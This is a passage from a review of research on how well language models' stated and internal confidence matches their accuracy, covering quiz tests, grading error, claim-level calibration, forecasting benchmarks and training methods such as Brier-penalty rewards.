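| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

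Discrimination carried over from trivia to every other task, though only weakly to some, and calibration carried over much less. In arithmetic, the trivia-trained model separated likely successes from likely failures very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the model trained on arithmetic. On the missing-word task, it predicted a low chance of success for almost every item, and its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

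The direction of the error was also hard to predict. Neither version of the model had trained on school mathematics. The version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on it, while the version trained on four tasks was better calibrated but overconfident.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Correct hints for mathematics problems raised P(IK) more than incorrect ones did, and hints taken from other problems lowered it. The model had been trained only on questions without articles or hints, so it can't only have memorized which trivia topics were difficult.

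The model might still have learned how hard questions are in general, rather than what it knew itself. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Each model's average P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knew the answer, was only about six percentage points higher on the questions it alone got right than on those the other alone got right. P(IK) therefore probably measured mostly difficulty common to both models.

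### Calibration before and after post-training

After pretraining, companies usually post-train a model to make it more useful and less likely to produce harmful answers. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, using some of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

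The comparison consisted of only two calibration plots for one test, and the plots included the probabilities of all four options for each question. Kadavath and colleagues noted that counting every option gives a lower ECE than counting only the top choice.

Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A 70% probability and answer B 30% on a certain kind of question, and A is right 70% of the time. A model trained to predict text does best by keeping these probabilities. A model rewarded for right answers does best by always choosing A. Its probability for A then approaches 100%, but A is still right only 70% of the time.

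Some of the damage RLHF does to calibration is reversible. Kadavath and colleagues had found that temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of their own RLHF models on three different tests. This is evidence that a recalibration formula can carry over from one quiz to another, though they warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways a single temperature can't fix.

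*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and one trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained on preferences between responses. Whether post-training harms calibration therefore seems to depend on the training objective.

### Asking the model for a number

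Even if post-training distorts token probabilities, a model might still be able to state its confidence accurately. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five models, using trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It compared the models' stated confidence with agreement among ten repeated answers. The table gives the ECE for GPT-4. The paper describes the gaps in its ECE as squared, so the figures may not be comparable with those from other studies.

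| Measure | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement on all three tests. Asking for four guesses, with a probability for each, improved calibration a lot except on trivia, where the error was already low. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychological research on considering alternatives, a technique similar to asking people to write down a reason against their answer. The improvements were less consistent for Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

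The differences between the columns matter as much as those between the rows. The test writers chose the misconception questions because people often get them wrong. GPT-4 stated much lower confidence on them than on trivia, but it was still overconfident. A good ECE on one quiz was therefore a poor guide to the same model's ECE on another.

Xiong and colleagues were less encouraging. They tested five models on eight sets of questions, including mathematics, professional law and business ethics. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. These are the averages across the eight sets:

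| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

GPT-4 had by far the lowest ECE, but even its AUROC was not far above chance. Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics from 28% to 80% and reduced its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55, meaning its confidence became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-4 got 93.6% of the same problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but because its stated confidence never varied, it gave no indication of which answers were wrong.

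When Xiong and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among five GPT-3.5 answers, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on school mathematics, but only from 0.52 to 0.66 on law. Errors in a calculation tend to produce different wrong answers, whereas a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it. This could explain why agreement did worse in Tian and colleagues' tests of factual recall.

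Stated confidence was still too high in later models. Michael and colleagues tested eleven of them on several kinds of question and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%.

### Why calibration seemed likely to improve with scale

By 2023, several results suggested that larger models would be better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found this trend among models trained in the same way, and GPT-4 did better than its predecessors in tests by Xiong and colleagues. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) also suggested that calibration might improve with scale. On medical licensing questions, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its chosen option an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

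Some of the improvement in ECE could have come from higher accuracy, with no change in confidence. The results from Kadavath and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because they found no clear relationship between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in one large collection. Larger models were also better at identifying which of their own answers were correct.

Later studies weakened the evidence that calibration improves with model size. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that calibration hardly depended on size among pretrained models, and that even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. It measured calibration over the meanings of answers, so the small models in the 2022 tests may have done worse partly because they handled lettered options badly. It also found that step-by-step reasoning could make models poorly calibrated. Barkan, Black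 and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that, on coding tasks, newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although Anthropic's Claude models improved.

The early tests also covered a narrow range of tasks, and researchers could quickly mark every answer right or wrong. The medical study used only multiple-choice questions, and Xiong and colleagues left out summaries and open-ended questions. The longest answers that Kadavath and colleagues tested were short programs and worked mathematics solutions. None of these studies tested models on forecasting events or completing long projects using tools.

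Even answers of a few words were difficult to grade. Tian and colleagues used a language model to check whether each answer meant the same as the official one. For trivia they had to use GPT-4, because GPT-3.5's grades differed too often from a human grader's.

Kadavath and colleagues also pointed out that pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing, so their tests could not distinguish confidence that an answer is true from confidence that people would give it. On most quizzes the two match, because people wrote the answer key. They can differ in original research, where the right answer may be one that nobody has written down.

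## Free-text answers and forecasts, 2023–2026

Software can grade a multiple-choice question by comparing the chosen letter with the key. For a free-text answer, someone has to decide whether "Hazell" matches "James Hazell", or whether an answer with the right year but the wrong town counts as correct. People disagree about such cases. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had two people judge the same answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 on ordinary trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones.

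Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on confidence in generated text, published between 2020 and 2026. In 61 of them, researchers used automatic graders, most often other language models, to judge the answers. Only 14 of those 61 papers checked the grader against human judgments.

### What a 5% grading error does

Suppose a grader reverses 5% of its verdicts at random. If the true share correct at some confidence level is a, then

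Measured share correct = 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.9a

A perfectly calibrated model might give 800 answers with 95% confidence and get 760 right, and give 200 with 50% confidence and get 100 right.

| | True verdicts | 5% of verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at 95% confidence | 95% | 90.5% |
| Correct at 50% confidence | 50% | 50% |
| Overconfidence score | 0 | +0.036 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.036 |
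| Brier score | 0.088 | 0.120 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The grader's errors alone have made the model look overconfident and worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The distortion grows with confidence. Answers given with 99% confidence would appear right only 94% of the time, so their error rate would look six times as high as it is. Grading error therefore matters most for the most accurate models.

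Some graders do better than this. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model grader agreed with a human on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. But Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found errors of about the size in the example when they graded 100 trivia answers from each of two models by matching text. They rechecked every answer marked wrong, reversed four verdicts for DeepSeek Flash and three for Claude Sonnet 5, and dropped one disputed question. Measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Claude, and calibration looked much better. They didn't recheck the answers marked right, so any wrong answers among them still counted as correct.

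Real grading errors are also not random. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, as a grader of GPT-4's answers. The grader accepted 91% of correct answers in plain wording but only 54% of the same answers when they were hedged. It rejected 46% of wrong answers in plain wording and 85% when they were hedged. With such a grader, a model that hedged at random would appear to hedge more often when it was wrong.

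Poor grading can also change which confidence method looks best. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven methods by AUROC on 300 questions, first with human verdicts and then with automatic ones. Under the worst graders, the method that was best under human verdicts often came fourth to sixth. Good methods' scores fell most, because wrong verdicts can hardly lower the score of a method that already ranks answers no better than chance. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that the same language model, used as a grader, gave different verdicts under different prompts.

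### Grouping answers by meaning

The variety of wordings also makes it hard to obtain a confidence figure. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, proposed Sem-ECE, which needs neither token probabilities nor the model's own estimate of its confidence. They asked each question 50 times and had GPT-5.4 group the answers by meaning. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the confidence, then calculated the ECE in the usual way.

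Using the same samples to choose an answer and to measure its frequency exaggerates confidence. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the one that appears more often in 50 samples will make up about 56% of them on average. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a held-out version, which chooses the answer from 25 samples and measures its frequency in the other 25. In this example, the held-out figure averages the correct 50%. When one answer is slightly more common than the other, the less common one sometimes appears more often in the first 25 samples, so the held-out figure is a little too low on average.

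The table compares the ECE of the models' stated confidence with that of the held-out version. SimpleQA has short factual questions, Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions in many subjects, and PopQA has questions about mostly obscure people and things. Each cell gives the ECE for stated confidence, then for agreement.

| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
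| GPT-5.4 | 0.52, 0.18 | 0.68, 0.45 | 0.38, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20, 0.35 | 0.46, 0.44 | 0.28, 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38, 0.17 | 0.79, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 0.61, 0.35 | 0.73, 0.58 | 0.43, 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 0.60, 0.51 | 0.81, 0.67 | 0.47, 0.47 |

Agreement had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 cases. The advantage may be slightly exaggerated, because Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a readable confidence figure as 100% confident. The held-out version also beat the same-sample version every time, but by no more than 0.02. Part of that gain can arise because the held-out version tends to give low estimates, which partly offsets the models' overconfidence.

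Even the better calibration figures are poor. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models got only 5% to 21% of questions right but often repeated the same wrong answer. On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer made up 84% of its samples on average but was right 48% of the time. More samples can't fix this mismatch, since they only give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats itself.

In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, agreement among repeated answers was worse than stated confidence at separating correct answers from errors. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement, so this was a weak version of the method, but a larger sample would probably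 still have missed those six errors.

### Answers framed as the model's own

Stated confidence depends on how the researcher asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the confidence question, or asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. These changes moved stated confidence across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a larger effect. They placed the same answer in either the model's message or the user's, which special markers separate in a chat, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true", a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

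The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared as the model's own. Each cell gives the increase in confidence, in percentage points, followed by the increase in ECE. The first two rows are averages for six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

| Models and questions | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, MMLU with options | 15.8, 0.098 | 18.1, 0.179 | 26.8, 0.261 |
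| Open models, MMLU without options | 7.5, 0.063 | 16.5, 0.148 | 19.6, 0.181 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU with options | 7.6, 0.077 | 11.2, 0.087 | 22.2, 0.113 |

Removing the answer options weakened the effect. The phrase method produced the largest open-ended increases, 19.6 points in confidence and 0.181 in ECE. Results varied widely by model. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence rose by 34 points with the phrase method, while Qwen3 30B's probability of "true" rose by less than one point.

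In the version with options, the researchers put each of the four options in turn into the model's message, including ones it would never have chosen. The four confidence figures should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options were in the model's message, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. The models were therefore overconfident in both cases, but much more so about answers that appeared to be their own. One would expect the opposite from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users.

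Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend showing a model its own answer as if a user had written it, then asking how confident it is in that answer. This lowers ECE without retraining. But ECE can fall simply because an overconfident model reports lower confidence in every answer, and confidence rose for both right and wrong answers when they were framed as the model's own. The method may therefore work like a recalibration formula, and could make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

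In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search for information over several rounds before answering. They asked four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for their confidence after the last search and again after writing the answer. All four versions had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) after writing the answer, although the evidence had not changed.

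One of these versions, trained to search and answer but not to state its confidence accurately, got 63% right on a trivia set and 11% on a set of multi-step questions. Its ECE was 0.27 on the first and 0.77 on the second. Its accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.88 and 0.90 on each of the eight question sets. If the agent was overconfident at every confidence level, this sum equals its average confidence, which was therefore about 89% however hard the questions were.

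### Confidence in a whole text and in each claim

A biography or research report can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. As with long mathematics solutions, the probability of the whole text doesn't help in judging it, because that probability falls with length whether or not the content is right (*Confidence over Time*, 2026).

One alternative is to compare a single confidence figure for the whole text with the share of its claims that are true. Another is to use a separate figure for each claim. Suppose a biography makes four claims, two of them true, and the model gives 10% to each true claim and 90% to each false one. Its average confidence and the share of true claims are both 50%, so the text looks perfectly calibrated, but the ECE over the individual claims is 0.90.

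*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared calibration on individual claims with calibration on whole texts. It tested seven open models writing about people, general topics and subjects from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o split each text into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. Calibration was generally worse for individual claims than for whole texts. When confidence in a claim was the share of repeated answers to the same prompt that supported it, Llama 3 8B had an expected calibration error of 0.100 for claims in biographies and 0.056 for whole biographies. On general topics the figures were 0.085 and 0.030.

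The study also reports much higher Brier scores for claims than for whole texts, but that comparison is unfair. A 70% forecast scores a perfect 0 on a text that is 70% true, but even a perfectly calibrated 70% forecast scores 0.21 on average for claims, because each claim is either true or false.

Rating claims separately and averaging the ratings also often gave a better-calibrated confidence for the whole text. When Llama 3 8B rated its confidence in a whole biography directly, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.387. Averaging its ratings of the individual claims reduced this to 0.257. For Mistral 7B, averaging slightly increased the ECE on biographies but lowered it on the other two sets.

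A model's confidence in its claims can be well calibrated on one set of questions but not on another. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, report an ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o's claims on trivia and 0.412 on questions about common misconceptions. Part of the difference may come from how confidence was measured, since the trivia figure used only agreement among repeated answers and the misconception figure used only the model's verdict on its own claims. Despite the low ECE on trivia, the AUROC there was only 0.62, so the confidence scores did little to separate true claims from false ones.

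In a small test of newer models, Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the claims against each person's Wikipedia article and marked 20 of the 100 as false, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts by hand. The final count was 83 true claims, five false ones and 12 that could not be settled from the article.

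Across the 88 settled claims, the model was slightly underconfident, with average confidence of 91% and accuracy of 94%. Its confidence was still high in the false claims, averaging 83% compared with 92% for the true ones, but five false claims are too few for a firm estimate. If all 12 unsettled claims were false, accuracy would fall to 83%, and the model would probably be overconfident.

Unsettled claims are a bigger problem in research reports, which often address questions with no agreed answer. In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) built an agent that divides a report into smaller questions, searches for evidence on each and attaches confidence scores to individual claims. The reports had no reference answers, so Yuan, Wang and Lei measured calibration on a separate set of difficult search questions. Their agent's normalized ECE on those questions was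 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.53 for the worst model tested.

These figures do not show how well calibrated the reports were. Combining findings, choosing what to leave out and drawing conclusions can introduce errors that the smaller questions don't test for. Yuan and colleagues also say their system increases users' trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the confidence scores are accurate.

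### Forecasts of real events

Forecasts avoid two weaknesses of quizzes. A model can't have memorized the outcome of an event that hasn't happened, and researchers can't pick questions that models have already got wrong. Researchers lose the first advantage if they test models on past events. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) set its searches to return only news from before each question was written, but they occasionally returned later articles.

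ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about events whose outcomes are still unknown. According to the research organization Epoch AI, some come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates the others from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. The generated questions are closer than the market questions to the random samples that Gigerenzer and Juslin called for, because no one picks them individually for being interesting.

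Studies of calibration have reached different conclusions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with market prices on 1,367 events from Kalshi, an American prediction market. All the selected models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the market, so readers could take their probabilities more literally. The leading commercial models had Brier scores similar to the market's. Because the events were the same, a similar Brier score with a lower calibration error suggests lower resolution, meaning the market was probably better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Sports made up 76% of the events, so the result may not hold for politics or business.

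*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reported less favourable results. On 300 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The paper cites typical Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.20 and an ECE of about 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters on similar questions, and concludes that models trail them mainly in calibration. But the human figures come from earlier work on different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

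Newer comparisons with human forecasters mostly measure accuracy. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead of the best models by 0.017 Brier points, after adjusting for question difficulty. By July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a statistically significant difference between the leading AI systems and superforecasters.

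In *Not So Fast*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. A separate contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which professionals and AI systems answered the same questions, gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

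Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal calibration, since accuracy scores also depend on resolution. A model that repeats a well-calibrated market price will also be well calibrated, even if it has no other information about the event. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of these forecasters had scored worse than that price and that none, including the superforecasters, was reliably better. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on the tournament's 104 matches and let them search for team news and betting prices. The models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the market.

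### Did quiz calibration predict forecasting calibration?

None of these studies measured the same models in the same way on both quizzes and forecasts, so they can't show whether the models best calibrated on quizzes were also best calibrated on forecasts. The size of a model's calibration error on a quiz does seem to be a poor guide to the size of its error on forecasts. Recent models had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.17 and 0.81 on hard factual questions, yet other recent models had lower ECEs than a betting market when forecasting real events. Calibration also varied among forecasts. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* found GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger errors on entertainment and technology.

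Free-text quizzes and forecasts also differ in ways that could affect a model's confidence. On a free-text quiz, the model rates an answer it has just written, which tends to raise its confidence. In a forecast, someone else describes the event, and the model can often start from a market price or how often similar events have happened. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds, such as questions about how one event would change the chances of another.

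## Training models to state calibrated confidence, 2025–2026

Researchers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately, or fit a separate formula that estimates the chance of success from the model's internal workings. Both approaches need questions with known answers, which usually come from quizzes. They help with consequential work only if the improvement carries over to material unlike the training questions.

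Research on image classifiers gave an early reason to doubt that calibration carries over. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, the one-number correction described earlier, kept ECE low on mildly distorted images but not on heavily distorted ones, because the researchers had chosen the temperature to fit the networks' accuracy on undistorted images.

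Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better on distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But when networks trained only on handwritten digits were given pictures of letters, most methods still produced high confidence.

### Why an honest probability earns the most

Companies often train models by reinforcement learning on questions that software can check, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. This reward pays as much for a lucky guess as for knowledge, and it gives the model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty:

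Reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

For a given answer, the model's stated confidence q affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. If p is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.30 for stating 100%, and 0.25 for stating 50%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

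With the penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The point for a right answer prevents this, because a model that states its true probability p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

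Damani and colleagues proved that other proper scoring rules work the same way if the penalty has an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it can bring the loophole back. Under that rule, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score zero.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward by considering when a model should decline to answer. If a user wants answers only when the chance of being right is above t, a right answer can earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer can lose t/(1 − t). Answering then has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Wu and colleagues first put a random t in each prompt, but the trained model's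 behavior barely changed with t. They then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward, suitably rescaled, over all values of t from 0 to 1, which gives exactly the formula above.

These proofs apply to the questions on which the model receives the reward. To estimate p, the model has to learn cues, and a cue that works on the training questions may fail elsewhere. For example, a model may learn that long calculations often go wrong, which doesn't help it judge whether it has remembered a date correctly.

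### Results on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the prompts, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

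| Training | ECE, same kind of question | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a separate model that estimates confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty roughly halved the ECE on unfamiliar questions, but it was still seven times as large as on the training task. Rewarding only right answers reduced the ECE on the training task because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but the model's confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Since its accuracy and ECE also add up to 100% on both groups of questions, it must have given a confidence near 100% every time.

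Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, asked a model for its confidence twice, before it reasoned about a problem and after it answered. They argued that the two estimates need different training targets. The first should predict how often the model would solve the problem over many attempts, and the second whether the answer it has just written is right. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, gives some evidence that models gain information about their accuracy by answering. On mathematics, two commercial models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29 before answering and 0.21 afterwards.

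Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the smaller model's confidence after answering. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Correct after training | ECE before and after training | AUROC before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.208, 0.028 | 0.644, 0.806 |
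| GPQA | 38% | 0.419, 0.093 | 0.584, 0.585 |
| Trivia | 63% | 0.276, 0.082 | 0.763, 0.809 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720, 0.296 | 0.592, 0.669 |

Calibration improved on every test, and on trivia the model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, the ECE fell by more than three-quarters but the AUROC did not change. The model had become less confident overall, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Stating 38% for every GPQA answer would have given a slightly better Brier score than the model's (0.236 against 0.246).

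If the model was overconfident at every level, the ECE implies that its average confidence fell from about 77% on mathematics to 35% on SimpleQA, where it was right only 5% of the time. Much like the people in the quiz experiments of the 1970s, it was less confident on questions that were harder for it, but not by nearly enough.

One of the rival methods in the same study behaved almost exactly like the forecaster who always says 70%. It asked for confidence only before reasoning. With the 30-billion-parameter model, its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, about as good as CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.508. All its scores match those of a model that states about 80% for every question:

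| Test | Correct | ECE reported | ECE if always 80.5% | Brier score reported | Brier score if always 80.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.191 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| Trivia | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

Finlay and colleagues therefore recommend reading the ECE together with the AUROC.

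Another of their comparisons shows that choosing a model by its calibration on familiar questions can mean choosing the one that is worse calibrated on unfamiliar ones. They swapped the training targets for confidence before reasoning and confidence after it. The 7-billion-parameter model with swapped targets had a slightly lower ECE on mathematics than the one with the original targets (0.024 against 0.028), but a higher ECE on all three unfamiliar tests, including 0.529 against 0.296 on SimpleQA.

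Wu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA. A smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459, and the AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, while accuracy stayed at about 6%. They concluded that a model can learn calibration separately from factual knowledge.

The higher AUROC supports part of this conclusion, because lowering every confidence by the same amount wouldn't raise AUROC. But the probabilities were still poor. The model's average confidence must have been around 50% on questions it almost always got wrong, and its Brier score of 0.341 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%.

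### A separate network that reads the model's activations

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. They trained a small separate network, called CoCal, to predict from a language model's internal activations whether its answer was right, without changing the language model's own training. CoCal learned from mathematics answers that Qwen3 8B produced throughout its reinforcement learning, including early failures.

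They then tested CoCal on five sets of factual questions. A version trained only on whether each answer was right had an average AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.666 for the Brier-penalty method of Damani and colleagues, 0.624 for a related reinforcement-learning method, and 0.667 for a network of the same design trained only on answers from the finished model. Agreement among ten repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than CoCal, with an AUROC of 0.739, but its ECE was 0.322.

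A version of CoCal that also learned how often the model solved each problem had an ECE of 0.104 on the factual questions, compared with 0.354, 0.483 and 0.176 for the other three trained methods. This is the best evidence so far that probabilities learned on one subject can remain fairly accurate on another, because the model's accuracy fell from 64% on the mathematics questions to 31% on the factual ones and CoCal's confidence fell by about as much.

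CoCal's average ECE on mathematics was almost the same, at 0.103, but this overstates the transfer. Four of the five mathematics sets had only 30 to 45 problems, and chance variation in such small sets raises ECE. Confidence was also poorly calibrated on some of the factual sets, averaging 44% on one where accuracy was 57%.

### Formulas that failed outside their own domain

Kale also worked with internal activations but reached the opposite result. Kale wanted to estimate confidence with little compute before the model wrote anything. The method starts with a formula that uses the activations after an answer to estimate whether the answer is right. Kale then fitted a second formula to predict that estimate from the activations before the answer.

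With 500 training examples, the before-answer formula had an average ECE across five open models of 0.19 on new questions from the same set. The average was 0.27 on a different set from the same domain, such as another collection of trivia. When Kale fitted the formula on one domain (facts, logic or mathematics) and tested it on another, the ECE was 0.56.

An ECE of 0.56 is much worse than the models would have scored by stating 50% every time. That would have given an ECE of at most 0.15, because Kale had balanced the questions so that the models got between 35% and 65% of them right. The formula must have given extreme and wrong probabilities to many answers, perhaps because activations in a new domain lie outside the range of the training examples. More examples from the original domain didn't reliably help. The ECE was 0.60 with 25 examples, 0.63 with 300 and 0.56 with 500.

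The contrast with CoCal probably has several causes. CoCal trained on far more answers and used activations from after the model had answered, which contain more information about success. Its training data also covered a wide range of success rates, because the model improved during training. No one has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

*Confidence over Time* tested whether patterns in a model's confidence during its reasoning, such as staying above a certain level from one step to another, apply to more than one kind of task. Patterns typical of wrong answers were similar across tasks, unlike those typical of right answers. The researchers reused patterns from a mixed collection of reasoning problems on multiple-choice science questions. With Qwen3 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.506 with all the reused patterns, 0.176 with only those typical of wrong answers, and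 0.005 with patterns found on the science questions themselves.

The low figure is less impressive than it looks, because the Brier scores are about what one would expect if the model got 97% of the science questions right and each method gave nearly the same confidence to every answer (around 47%, 80% and 97%). The reused patterns may have failed mainly because the science questions were so easy. Results for Llama 3 8B were mixed. On mathematics, its ECE was lower with all the reused patterns (0.077) than with patterns found on mathematics (0.104).

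### Rankings that transferred better than probabilities

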